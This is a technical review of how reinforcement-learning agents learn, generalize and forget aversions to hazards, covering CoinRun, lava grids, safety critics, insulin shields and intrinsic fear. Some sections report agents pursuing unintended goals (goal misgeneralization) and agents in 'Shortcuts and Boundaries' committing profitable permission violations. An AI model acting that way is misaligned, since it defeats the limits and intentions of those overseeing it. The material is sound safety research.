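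Agents trained on more levels usually perform better on new ones, even though their critics were less stiff in these measurements. Low stiffness is therefore not a general sign of poor performance on new levels, and stiffness is more useful for comparing agents trained on the same levels. When an agent learns an aversion from more levels, lower stiffness may mean that each penalty helps correct fewer other values, but the agent also meets more kinds of hazard and more safe examples to compare them with.

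To reduce memorization, Moon and colleagues first tried two known methods for limiting the size of value estimates. One lowers the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, so a penalty 200 steps away counts for 37% of its size instead of 82%. The other adds a cost of αV²/2 to the loss. For a single state with target R, the estimate that minimizes the combined loss is

V = R / (1 + α)

With α = 0.05, the value used, a target of −1 gives an estimate of −0.95. This method pulls both high and low values towards zero. Both methods improved average performance on training levels and on new ones, but the estimates stopped rising too early in training and remained below the true values.

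Their own method, DCPG, trains the critic less often and on more data. It improves the policy for several rounds while keeping the value estimates close to where they were, then trains the critic on all the experience from those rounds while keeping the policy fixed. When the agent runs into a hazard, the actor can respond almost immediately, but the critic learns about it later, together with many other states. If some of those are safe states that look like the hazard, training on them can limit how far the low value spreads.

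DCPG had higher stiffness than PPG when both were trained on the same number of levels. On new ProcGen levels, DCPG scored 84.5% higher than PPO, while PPG scored 60.3% higher. A version of DCPG that also learned to distinguish real transitions from false ones scored 102.2% higher than PPO. This extra task requires features that capture what actions do, much as dynamics awareness did in the maze. The gains over PPO varied widely between games. In BigFish, DCPG raised the average score from 3.4 to 23.1, but in CoinRun it scored 8.5 to PPO's 8.8.

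These results seem to conflict with the idea that actors and critics should have separate networks, since DCPG uses a shared one. Moon and colleagues also tested a version of DCPG on four games with a second, separate critic that evaluated actions and was trained as often as PPG's. The delayed critic stayed in the actor's network only to shape its features. This version still did better than PPG on new levels. Learning values can evidently help an actor if the critic doesn't adapt too quickly to a small set of recent states.

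The two studies also disagree about how well DAAC performs. Raileanu and Fergus ranked it above PPG, while Moon and colleagues found that it improved on PPO by only 37% and ranked it well below PPG. The original DAAC results used different settings for each game, whereas Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game, so some of DAAC's original advantage may have come from tuning.

DCPG's gains are consistent with earlier ProcGen results from Lyle and colleagues, who used distillation, and Tang and colleagues, who reduced churn, the unwanted changes that an update causes outside its batch. DCPG also limits churn by holding the value estimates steady while the policy changes. Reducing churn is compatible with increasing stiffness, because stiffness measures only whether the changes that do spread are in a helpful direction.

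### The agents that ignored the coin

Good performance on new levels doesn't show which feature the agent has learned to value. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that had learned to run to the end would do as well as one that had learned to find the coin. Training on an unlimited set of levels closed the generalization gap, but it didn't show which of the two the agent had learned, because the coin was at the end of those levels too.

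In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a coin at the end of each level, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still had to avoid obstacles on the way, so their skills had carried over to the changed levels. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted the training rewards but was not the intended one.

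A linear value function shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature responds to the coin and another to the wall at the end of the level. The wall takes up more of the image, so its feature equals 3 when the wall is in view, while the coin's feature equals 1 when the coin is in view. In training, the two always appear together, and the target value is 1. If both weights start at zero, training raises them in proportion to their features until they reach 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the wall, which together give the correct value of 1. If the coin is then moved away from the wall, the function assigns a value of 0.1 to a view of the coin alone and 0.9 to a view of the wall alone.

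The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) would fit the training levels equally well. Adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because the error is already zero for both. Adding levels where the wall appears without the coin and the target is 0 would distinguish them, since only (1, 0) fits both kinds of level. More levels therefore help only if they add this kind of variety.

Methods that remove level-specific detail don't solve this problem either. The wall at the end appears in every level, so a network can ignore differences between levels and still value the wall instead of the coin. Garcin and colleagues' bound on the generalization gap concerns information about which training level the agent is in, so it can't rule out this mistake. IDAAC discourages features that reveal how far the agent has progressed, which might make the wall less prominent. But in ordinary CoinRun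 levels the coin also reveals the agent's progress, so IDAAC doesn't favor the coin over the wall.

The agents ran past the coin, which shows that the reward had not trained them to seek it as intended, but not that they valued the end of the level highly. They may have learned only to run right and avoid obstacles, which is the correct policy in every training level, even when the coin and the wall are out of view. In an actor-critic agent, the critic might also assign a high value to the coin while the actor runs past it, because only the actor chooses the actions. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing the actor's and critic's outputs on images that differ only in whether the coin or the wall is present.

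In standard CoinRun, avoiding an obstacle helps only because it lets the agent reach the coin later. When the agents ran past the coin with learning switched off, they kept avoiding obstacles, even though this no longer brought them closer to any reward. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the critic gave the obstacles low values or the actor had simply learned when to jump.

An aversion can also become attached to the wrong feature. Suppose every lava cell in training lies next to a dark wall, and the wall's feature is again three times as strong as the lava's. If the target is −1, the same calculation gives lava alone a value of −0.1 and the wall alone a value of −0.9. The agent would then avoid harmless dark walls, but it might cross lava with no wall beside it to reach a small reward. Testing it on new levels from the same generator would not reveal the mistake, because their lava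 would also lie next to dark walls.

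## Avoiding known hazards in unseen levels and tasks

An agent can mistake a dark wall for the danger if the wall always stands beside the lava. In the five-by-five grids used by Kenton and colleagues, the lava could lie anywhere, so no other feature consistently appeared beside it. DQNs trained to convergence on 1,000 of these grids still walked into lava in unseen ones.

This test changed only the layout. The lava was the same red cell as in training and carried the same penalty, so the agent had to recognize a familiar object in a new place. An agent can face harder changes. Its task or body may change while the hazard stays the same, as when a robot that has learned not to fall has to walk faster. The hazard may also be of a new kind, such as an acid pool for an agent that has met only lava. Any aversion to the acid would then have to come from penalties for something else.

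Kenton and colleagues counted entering the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. They therefore measured both how many unseen grids the agent solved and in how many it entered the lava. An agent that never moved would avoid the lava in every grid but solve none of them.

The experiments also varied how much the agent could see. It had either the whole map or a map that began with only the three-by-three area around it and filled in as it moved. Agents solved more unseen grids with the whole map, but the rate of catastrophes was similar in both versions. A neighbouring lava cell is visible either way, so a lack of information about the lava probably doesn't explain the deaths.

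### Averaging nine networks

One remedy was to take the move with the highest average estimate across the nine DQNs. This ensemble entered lava in fewer unseen grids than a single DQN.

In the linear example with lava and a harmless red door, the acid pool's value depended on the starting weights. The same example shows what averaging can and can't correct. Suppose the three starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training on lava and the door, the estimates are as follows.

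| State | True value | Mean estimate | Standard deviation, one function | Standard deviation, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acid pool | −1 | −0.67 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Harmless puddle | 0 | −0.67 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Electric fence | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single function has a 12% chance of giving the acid pool a positive value, while the average of nine has about a 0.03% chance. Averaging removes most of the error caused by random starting weights, but not the errors that all nine functions share. The puddle has the same features as the pool, so averaging makes the agent give both a low value more reliably. The fence has none of the three features, so all nine functions give it a value of exactly 0, and the agent has no aversion to it and no sign that anything is unusual.

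Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, derive a similar result for infinitely wide networks that learn by TD. When training has converged, the average estimate for a new state s over all random starting weights is

V(s) = k(s)(K − γK')⁻¹r

Here k(s) lists the kernel values between s and the training states, K holds the kernel values among the training states, K' holds the kernel values between their successors and the training states, and r lists the rewards. The starting weights no longer appear but the kernel does, so even an infinitely large ensemble would lower the value of a harmless object if the kernel linked it closely to lava.

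### A classifier that blocks dangerous moves

Kenton and colleagues' other main remedy was a separate classifier network that learned to recognize fatal moves. During the DQN's training, they stored every state and action and labeled whether the move ended in lava, and afterwards they trained the classifier on this data. At test time, the DQN proposed its highest-valued move. If the classifier predicted a probability of catastrophe above a threshold, it blocked the move, and the DQN proposed its next choice. If the classifier blocked every move, the episode ended.

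Suppose the DQN's value estimates are 0.6 for left, 0.5 for up and 0.2 for right, and the classifier's probabilities of danger are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 rules out left, so the agent takes the highest-valued remaining action, up. The DQN's estimate for left is still wrong, but it no longer determines the move. The intrinsic fear method instead feeds predicted danger back into the agent's rewards.

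The classifier has some advantages over the value function. Its labels record only what happened on the next step, so it cannot pick up errors from bootstrapped estimates. It also trained on every recorded death, while the DQN's replay memory held 10,000 experiences and replaced them as training went on. A DQN that has learned to reach the goal rarely enters lava, so its memory may contain few examples of doing so.

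Blocking reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids, the blocked DQN solved fewer unseen grids than the plain one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier raised too many false alarms and so stopped some episodes early. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, which leave grids unsolved, but more missed alarms, which let the agent die. The researchers also combined the classifier with the nine-network ensemble, but no method solved every unseen grid.

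The classifier can block only the final step into danger, so it cannot help if an earlier action has left the agent with only fatal moves.

### Lava several steps after the mistake

This limitation matters in CoinRun, the platform game with procedurally generated levels. Kenton and colleagues simplified it by removing every obstacle except lava. Agents received +5 for the coin and −5 for falling into lava or for taking more than 1,000 steps. The researchers trained five PPO agents on each training set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, with different starting weights and 10 million steps per agent.

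Combining the five agents did not clearly reduce deaths in unseen levels compared with a single agent, whether by majority vote on the next action or by averaging the numbers from which each actor computes its action probabilities. Combining them helped slightly with 10 training levels. Agents with dropout, which disables random units, did worse than ordinary PPO.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results in CoinRun differ from those in the grids because of the delay between mistake and harm. In a grid, the agent dies one step after choosing the wrong move, so it can learn that the move is fatal directly from the penalty that follows. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and cannot change course in mid-air. It therefore has to connect the penalty with the jump, and the right moment to jump depends on the distance to the lava, the width of the gap and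 the agent's speed.

The comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The grid ensemble averaged the values of DQNs, whereas the CoinRun ensembles combined the actions of PPO actors. PPO's critics may have given a dangerous position a low value without affecting the agent's next move. CoinRun also has more varied images and longer episodes, and its ensembles had five members instead of nine.

### Disagreement as a warning

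The critics did prove useful as an alarm. Kenton and colleagues took the five value estimates for the current state and combined their mean μ and standard deviation σ into a score:

U = αμ + βσ

The coefficients α and β set the weights of the mean and the standard deviation in the score. Suppose all five critics estimate a value of 3 in one state, but estimate 5, 5, 5, 1 and −1 in another. The mean is 3 in both states, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and about 2.5 in the second. With α = −1 and β = 1, the scores are −3 and −0.5, so the second state is more likely to trigger a request for human help.

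The researchers tested the alarm on 1,000 unseen levels. They varied the score that triggered it and compared the share of deaths it caught with the share of safe moments that set it off. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a death one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels.

The timing limits the practical value of this result. One step before the lava, a CoinRun agent is usually already in the air. An alarm at that point could let a person stop the episode, but it would come too late to correct the jump. An alarm ten steps ahead would leave more time to act, but disagreement improved those earlier predictions less.

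Lava and running out of time both gave a reward of −5, so a low mean value could mean either that the agent was about to die or that it was stuck. The classifier in the grids didn't have this problem because its labels covered only lava.

### Replacing the ensemble with a single measure

Training several complete value functions is expensive. Zanger and colleagues propose a cheaper way to measure how much such functions would disagree. They start with a network g that has random weights and never changes. A second network, u, learns by TD from artificial rewards computed from g:

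r = g(s,a) − γg(s',a')

These rewards are defined so that g(s,a) equals r + γg(s',a'), which makes g a correct value function for them. u can learn to match g if the training data cover everything the policy will do later. If the policy leads to an action missing from the data, nothing corrects u there, and the squared difference between u and g measures the uncertainty.

Bootstrapping carries this uncertainty back to earlier steps, as it does a penalty. Suppose u differs from g by e for an action missing from the data. One step earlier, the target for u is r + γu(s',a'), which differs from g by γe. Two steps earlier, the difference is γ²e. With γ = 0.7, these differences are 70% and 49% of e. A simpler method, random network distillation, trains u to copy g directly and measures only how unfamiliar the current input is. It could miss a risky jump from a familiar take-off to an unfamiliar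 landing.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared difference between u and g equals the variance of an ensemble's value estimates. One network with M separate outputs gives the same distribution of uncertainty estimates as M + 1 independently trained value functions.

Tests of the method used grids with four coloured doors. Agents learned from stored data collected by a policy that systematically failed in some cases, such as when the door was on the north wall. At the start of each test, the agent could reject some of the doors, and it was then scored on an attempt at one of the rest. To score well, it had to recognize which tasks it had not learned from the data.

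| Method for choosing which doors to reject | Average return, smallest grids | Average return, largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Difference between u and g | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The single model did about as well as the ensemble of 35. It could plausibly replace the five critics that predicted deaths in CoinRun, particularly because it carries uncertainty back from later steps. The nine DQNs in the grids helped because their value estimates were averaged. The single model could not replace them, since the difference between u and g shows how uncertain a value estimate is but does not improve it.

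The door experiments contained no hazards, so they don't show that the method would have predicted the deaths in CoinRun. Like the ensemble, the method also gives no warning when every member makes the same error. If all of them would give an electric fence the same wrong value, the predicted variance is zero.

### Carrying a safety critic to a new task

An ordinary value function mixes danger with the rewards of a particular task. If the goal moves, the agent may have to relearn both. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, separated them by training a safety critic, a second value function that estimates only the discounted probability of a future failure:

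Q_safe(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))γ_safe E[Q_safe(s',a')]

I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over possible next states and actions. The formula is the TD target with failures in place of rewards. It can assign risk to an action several steps before the harm, which Kenton and colleagues' classifier could not do.

The researchers trained the safety critic on one task, in a setting where failures were tolerable, and then used it to restrict the agent's actions while the agent learned another task. At each step the policy proposes several actions. The agent discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold and chooses among the rest. If all of them are above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this typically steadied the robot but meant forgoing further reward in that episode.

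The safety critic's own discount factor limits how far ahead it can prevent harm. With the default values of γ_safe = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, a failure that is certain to occur in six steps has an estimated risk of 0.12, so the agent rejects the action. If the failure is seven steps ahead, the estimate falls to 0.08 and the agent allows the action. A larger discount factor would let the critic prevent failures from further away, but it would also spread estimation errors to earlier states.

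The critic also learns that a careful action is dangerous if reckless behaviour follows it in the training data. For the same reason, a mouse guided by a random walker's values stays away from cheese it could safely reach. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collected the critic's data with a policy that the critic already restricted. They also favoured actions with risks just below the threshold, which supplied examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. In practice, they still used the unrestricted policy for the next action in the target, because the critic rejected too many safe actions early in training.

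They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a navigation task, a narrow bridge between two lava pits led to the goal, and random disturbances could push the agent off. A longer route avoided the pits. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4 without falling. A variant of this task raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25%. In the third, a robotic hand that had learned to give a cube a quarter turn had to add an eighth of a turn without dropping it.

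With the safety critic, the navigation agent fell in about 1% of attempts while it learned the new task. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without the critic. Learned caution can also prevent actions that a harder task requires. With the critic, the robot hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it became better at turning the cube with the unrestricted algorithm.

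The threshold controlled this trade-off in the navigation task. The agent went around the pits when the maximum risk was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. The user can therefore make the agent more or less cautious without changing what it has learned about lava.

All these tests used familiar hazards, because the definition of failure was the same in both stages and only the task or the physical conditions changed. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the method keeps risk below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the safety critic is accurate and that the training data cover all the states and actions the agent meets in the new task. An acid pool outside those data would violate the second assumption. They leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

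### Learning risk from varied environments

If the new conditions are unknown, an agent can train under many different conditions and learn how much outcomes vary. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a method based on this idea. CARL learns an ensemble of models that predict the next state and the probability of a catastrophe. To choose an action, it simulates many action sequences, scores them, takes the first action of the best one and then plans again.

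One version scores a sequence by the average reward in the worst half of its simulated outcomes. The other subtracts an explicit penalty for danger:

score = predicted reward − λ × predicted danger

A plan's predicted danger is the sum, over its steps, of the share of models that put the probability of a catastrophe above a threshold β, usually 0.5. Three of the tasks used five models and a penalty weight λ of 50,000, so a single model predicting a catastrophe at one step lowered the plan's score by 10,000 points. In a driving task, reaching the goal earned a bonus of only 100, so the agent would accept a predicted crash only if the alternatives looked at least as dangerous.

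CARL uses its models to predict what will happen and calculates the penalty for danger while planning, instead of learning a low value for dangerous states. Changing the models can therefore change its behaviour without any update to a value function, although the models still generalize through shared weights.

Zhang and colleagues trained CARL under one range of conditions, tested it mainly outside that range, and let the models keep learning during the test.

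| Task | Training conditions | Test conditions | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.5 | Pole or cart falls |
| Turning a corner by car | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075 to 0.2 | Car touches the road's edge |
| Running on two legs | One of several joints disabled | A different joint disabled | Head touches the floor |
| Rotating two balls in a robotic hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 to 0.029 | A ball drops |

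The version with an explicit danger penalty generally did best far from the training conditions. With the widest car, every other method hit the road's edge in nearly every attempt. CARL hit it much less often and was the only method to complete the turn. It drove more slowly and took a wider line. In the hand task, CARL dropped the balls less often than the same planner without the danger penalty, at every ball size tested. In the running task, it had the fewest head contacts and earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the planner without the penalty.

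With pole lengths of 1.5 or more, nearly all methods failed in every attempt. Despite its caution, CARL usually failed too, but it kept the pole up for longer. It also received slightly less reward than the other methods in the pole and car tasks when conditions were within the training range.

The hazards were again familiar, though in the driving task a wider car changed which positions counted as a collision. The agent had to learn that the car now reached the edge sooner, but it had already encountered the edge many times.

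When the researchers made the car more cautious by lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25, it often did not turn because it rated any approach to the corner as dangerous. Sometimes it then hit other stretches of road edge that it had not encountered in training. The learned aversion to one edge had not spread reliably to others, and avoiding the familiar edge took the car into an unfamiliar one. Greater aversion to a known hazard can therefore make an agent less safe overall.

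### Newer results with patients and unseen targets

Much recent work treats harm as a cost separate from reward. The agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit:

maximize E[Σγᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σγᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit. An agent that meets the limit in training may still exceed it in an environment where the same action has a different effect. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated diabetes patients, whose sensitivity to insulin differs in ways the agent can't observe directly.

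Researchers trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin and meals, across three combinations of diabetes type and treatment and three age groups. Policies that kept patients safe in training frequently violated the safety requirements with unseen patients. The hazard, blood glucose that is too low or too high, was the same for all patients, but a dose that was safe for one could harm another.

A shield similar to Kenton and colleagues' classifier restored much of the lost safety. It predicts how the policy's most probable doses will change glucose, and lowers the probability of doses that would take glucose outside safe limits. Unlike the classifier in the grids, the shield adapts to each patient by finding the mixture of learned typical glucose curves that best fits the patient's recent data. For two of the strongest algorithms, it increased the time glucose spent in the target range by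 13 to 14%.

The shield also has to avoid being too cautious. If glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, the shield forces the agent to recommend sugar and blocks insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it does not override the policy, because small prediction errors in this range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

Adaptation can also start from a policy that already behaves safely, as in SOOPER, the method introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout learning in all the tasks with changed dynamics. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents with obstacles and goals near the centre, then tested them on structurally different layouts. Training with varied cost budgets helped the agents adjust to the budget set for the new layouts.

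Safe behaviour may nevertheless be harder to generalize than the task itself. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) compared agents that imitated a safe teacher with agents that imitated one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter had to fly to different targets, and the safe teacher either avoided fixed, banned regions or prepared for disturbances such as gusts of wind. In another, a small language model learned to handle customer records. The table shows how far the agents' actions differed from their teachers' (lower is better).

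| Task | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignored safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoided banned regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepared for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignored safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Followed safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

Errors on training tasks were small with every quadcopter teacher. On unseen targets, the error was almost six times as large with the teacher that avoided banned regions as with the one that ignored them.

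Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than unsafe behaviour does. Suppose a banned block lies between the quadcopter and a row of targets. Moving the target slightly barely changes the direct flight through the block, but it can switch the shortest safe route from the left side to the right. The safe route an agent has learned for one target is then a poor guide to the route for the next.

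They prove a version of this for simple linear systems with disturbances. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the best control rule for a given change in the task. For a one-dimensional system that retains a fraction a of its state at each step, with its other parameters set to 1, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least 1/(6a) times as large with safety as without it. This lower bound is about 1.7 for a = 0.1 and 17 for a = 0.01. For a = 0.25 it is 0.67, so it does not guarantee that safety adds difficulty, although the Lipschitz constant was consistently larger with safety in their simulations.

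The theorem doesn't cover banned regions, and all the agents learned by imitation instead of from penalties. The table measures differences in action rather than crashes, and some of these differences may be harmless while even a small one beside a banned region may cause harm. The result still suggests why training on more tasks may improve performance faster than safety. Even if a value function assigns a low value to the right region, the agent must still be able to find the new route around it.

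### Hazards of a new kind

To test directly whether aversion extends to new kinds of hazard, researchers could penalize an agent for entering lava and then place it near acid for the first time. The test would also need harmless objects that resemble the acid in some respects, because otherwise an agent that avoided everything unfamiliar would pass without having learned which things are dangerous. The agent would also need a visible clue connecting acid with lava, since no method can distinguish acid from a puddle if both produce identical inputs.

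*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) comes close to this. Its agents receive instructions about which regions to reach and which to avoid, and they learn what "reach" and "avoid" mean for any region, so they can avoid one whose label never appeared in training. However, the instructions identify the new hazard, so the agents only have to apply what they learned about avoiding regions and don't have to discover that this one is dangerous.

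*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides evidence of transfer between different kinds of violation. Its agents could sometimes gain by crossing a boundary when their permissions prohibited it. One group received safety feedback on a reporting task and then faced a resource-allocation task with different operations and a different objective. In 48 attempts at the reporting task under restricted permission, the trained agents committed no violations of the measured kind. They committed profitable violations in 17 of 62 attempts at new allocation tasks (27.4%), compared with 28 (45.2%) for agents trained only to do the tasks.

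Safety feedback on one task therefore reduced violations on another, but most violations remained. Since permissions mattered in both tasks, the agents may have learned to consider permissions without becoming generally averse to causing harm. An acid pool has no stated permissions, so this result gives little reason to expect an agent penalized only for lava to avoid it.

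## Why learned aversion behaves differently from learned attraction

An agent that is attracted to an object keeps returning to it, and every visit corrects its estimate of the object's value. Once an agent has learned to avoid lava, it stops collecting the experience that would correct its estimate. A mistaken aversion can therefore last a long time, while a correct one can fade as updates for other states change the network weights that those states share with lava.

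### The experience that avoidance removes

In the linear example, an agent trained only on lava gives the harmless red door a value of −0.5. Suppose walking past the door is worth 0, and the agent picks one of its four moves at random 10% of the time. The agent then goes through the door 2.5% of the times it stands in front of it. Going through removes a fifth of the error each time, so the agent needs to go through 11 times, which takes about 440 visits to the door, to bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true value. If it had overvalued the door by 0.5 instead, it would have gone through on 92.5% of visits and needed only about 12 of them. Without random moves, the agent would correct its estimate of the undervalued door only if updates elsewhere happened to do so.

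An agent corrects its overvaluation of an object only if it learns from worse-than-expected outcomes. *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* (Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) describes a brain-inspired model in which better-than-expected outcomes change one set of weights and worse-than-expected outcomes change another. The agent quickly generalized both rewards and punishments to similar places, which helped it explore a grid safely and efficiently. When the researchers impaired learning from worse-than-expected outcomes and added noise to the generalization, the agent developed distorted values after repeatedly seeking rewards in a grid without punishments.

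A correct aversion can weaken while the agent avoids lava, because no update pulls lava's value back to −1 while updates for other states still change the weights for redness and liquid edges. If the agent first learns about lava and then trains only on the red door and a harmless puddle until both are worth 0, lava's value rises from −1 to −0.25. The agent would then step into lava to avoid a detour it values at −0.3. The three features can represent all three values correctly, with weights of (−1, 0, 1), so the aversion weakens because lava examples are missing, not because the model lacks capacity.

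A broad aversion slows this process because an agent that also avoids red doors and puddles rarely generates the updates that would raise lava's value. Correcting these mistaken aversions without fresh examples of lava can therefore weaken the correct aversion to lava.

### Why DQNs forget catastrophes

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) argues that DQNs are bound to lose correct aversions in this way. As a DQN's policy improves, catastrophes become rare, and eventually the last examples drop out of its replay memory. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent no longer trains on it.

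Keeping every experience only postpones the problem. A hundred falls make up 1% of 10,000 stored experiences but 0.001% of 10 million. At the larger size, an agent training on random batches of 32 would see a fall about once in 3,000 updates. A table would keep its entry for the fall unchanged no matter how rarely the agent fell.

The researchers designed a small task, Adventure Seeker, to expose the failure. The agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 to the left or right at each step, with some random noise. Its reward equals its position, so reward increases as it climbs to the right. If it goes past either end, it falls and the episode ends. A DQN quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training its policy collapsed to always moving right. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the reward. Moving right leads to higher rewards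 everywhere a careful agent spends its time, and a network can easily extend that pattern to the edge.

The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. It repeatedly dropped the pole, learned to avoid doing so, and then forgot what it had learned.

### A fear model with its own memory

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the states within that radius go into a danger memory, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe memory. The second network trains on equal numbers from each, and the danger memory never discards anything. The DQN's learning target becomes

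r + γ max Q(s',a') − λF(s')

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. Classifiers that block moves leave the agent's values alone, but this penalty lowers them directly. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so even a 10% predicted chance of falling cost 4 points, four times the highest possible reward for a step. In the Atari games λ was 0.5, and every lost life counted as a catastrophe.

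| Task | Fear radius | Result compared with an ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 steps | All agents stopped falling within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 steps | Far better performance |
| *Seaquest* | 5 steps | Similar death rate, higher reward |
| *Asteroids* | 5 steps | Fewer deaths, higher reward |
| *Freeway* | 5 steps | Learned to score, while the DQN never did in the time allowed |

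In *Seaquest*, the agent died about as often as before but scored more. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a style of play that earned higher rewards by accepting deaths. An agent will accept a penalty in the target if the reward is large enough.

The DQN's failures may have a cause besides forgetting. If missing examples were the only problem, replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN should have fixed it, but the researchers tried this and saw no improvement. They conclude that the agent also needs the wider danger zone. In Cart-Pole, a short radius worked on some runs and failed on others. On the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only for the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. On the better runs, it often gave predictions between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mildly dangerous positions from hopeless ones.

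Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states also makes the fear model overestimate danger. Suppose a state accounts for 10 of the 1,000 entries in the danger memory and 1,000 of the million in the safe memory. Catastrophe followed about 1% of the agent's visits to it. But in the balanced training data, the state is ten times as common among the dangerous examples as among the safe ones, so a well-fitted model outputs 0.91. Keeping a permanent memory of danger prevents forgetting, but it can also preserve mistakes from the agent's early, unskilled attempts.

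Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 with the λ used for Atari, but 0.4 with the λ used for Adventure Seeker.

### Do positive values outlast prohibitions?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the essay *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* that aversions have a deeper weakness. He imagines training an AI in realistic situations where it could kill people and penalizing it whenever it does. Even if this training leaves a strong tendency not to kill, he expects that tendency to be fragile. He presents the argument as guesses and intuitions.

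His first premise is that an attraction builds on itself, because each success trains behaviour that leads to more successes. For example, a baby learns to drink juice that is in front of her. Later, she turns and sees juice nearby, and drinking it reinforces turning around. Later still, she wanders towards juice from further away, and drinking it reinforces approaching it.

With Q-learning, a false reward spread much further than a false penalty in the chain of states with a fixed value at one end, because the agent could always step away from the penalty. The fear radius gives a penalty some of the backward spread that a reward gets automatically. The difference is smaller in a critic that evaluates an error-prone or random policy.

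The second premise is that a successful prohibition receives little further training. If the AI is about to kill someone and doesn't, the outcome may be slightly better than predicted, which reinforces the prohibition a little. But not killing doesn't lead to new situations in which not killing is reinforced again, so Turner expects the prohibition to remain simple.

Several readers doubted that learned aversion and attraction behave differently because one is negative and the other positive. One proposed that reinforcement depends on how much the outcome varies with the agent's choices. If a person can easily stay far from any chance of killing, the outcome is the same whatever they do, and they have nothing to learn. Someone who always carries a juice dispenser, or who is in a desert without juice, also has nothing to learn about finding it. Another reader suggested that a rule against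 killing would become more sophisticated where accidental killing was easy. Turner agreed but replied that the rule would still not steer the agent towards situations that train it further. The same reader answered that avoidance can also take several steps of planning, as when someone avoids mouldy food by throwing out old food and buying fresh ingredients.

The forgetting results support the premise that successful avoidance cuts off training. They also suggest that Turner underestimates the problem, since the DQN's avoidance disappeared rather than just staying simple. However, they favour the readers' explanation over his. Neither Adventure Seeker nor Cart-Pole contains a negative reward, and the Cart-Pole agent loses only future rewards when the pole falls. It still forgot how to avoid falling, because its knowledge of situations it had stopped visiting faded.

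Turner's third premise is that the agent's other values work against the prohibition. An AI that wants to make paperclips can make more if nothing forbids killing. It might therefore settle on plans that don't make it think of the killing, so the prohibition never activates. One reader replied that an agent could want not to kill. This would lead it to make plans, whereas merely lacking the wish to kill only filters them. Another observed that people often organize their lives around avoiding pain or a loss of status.

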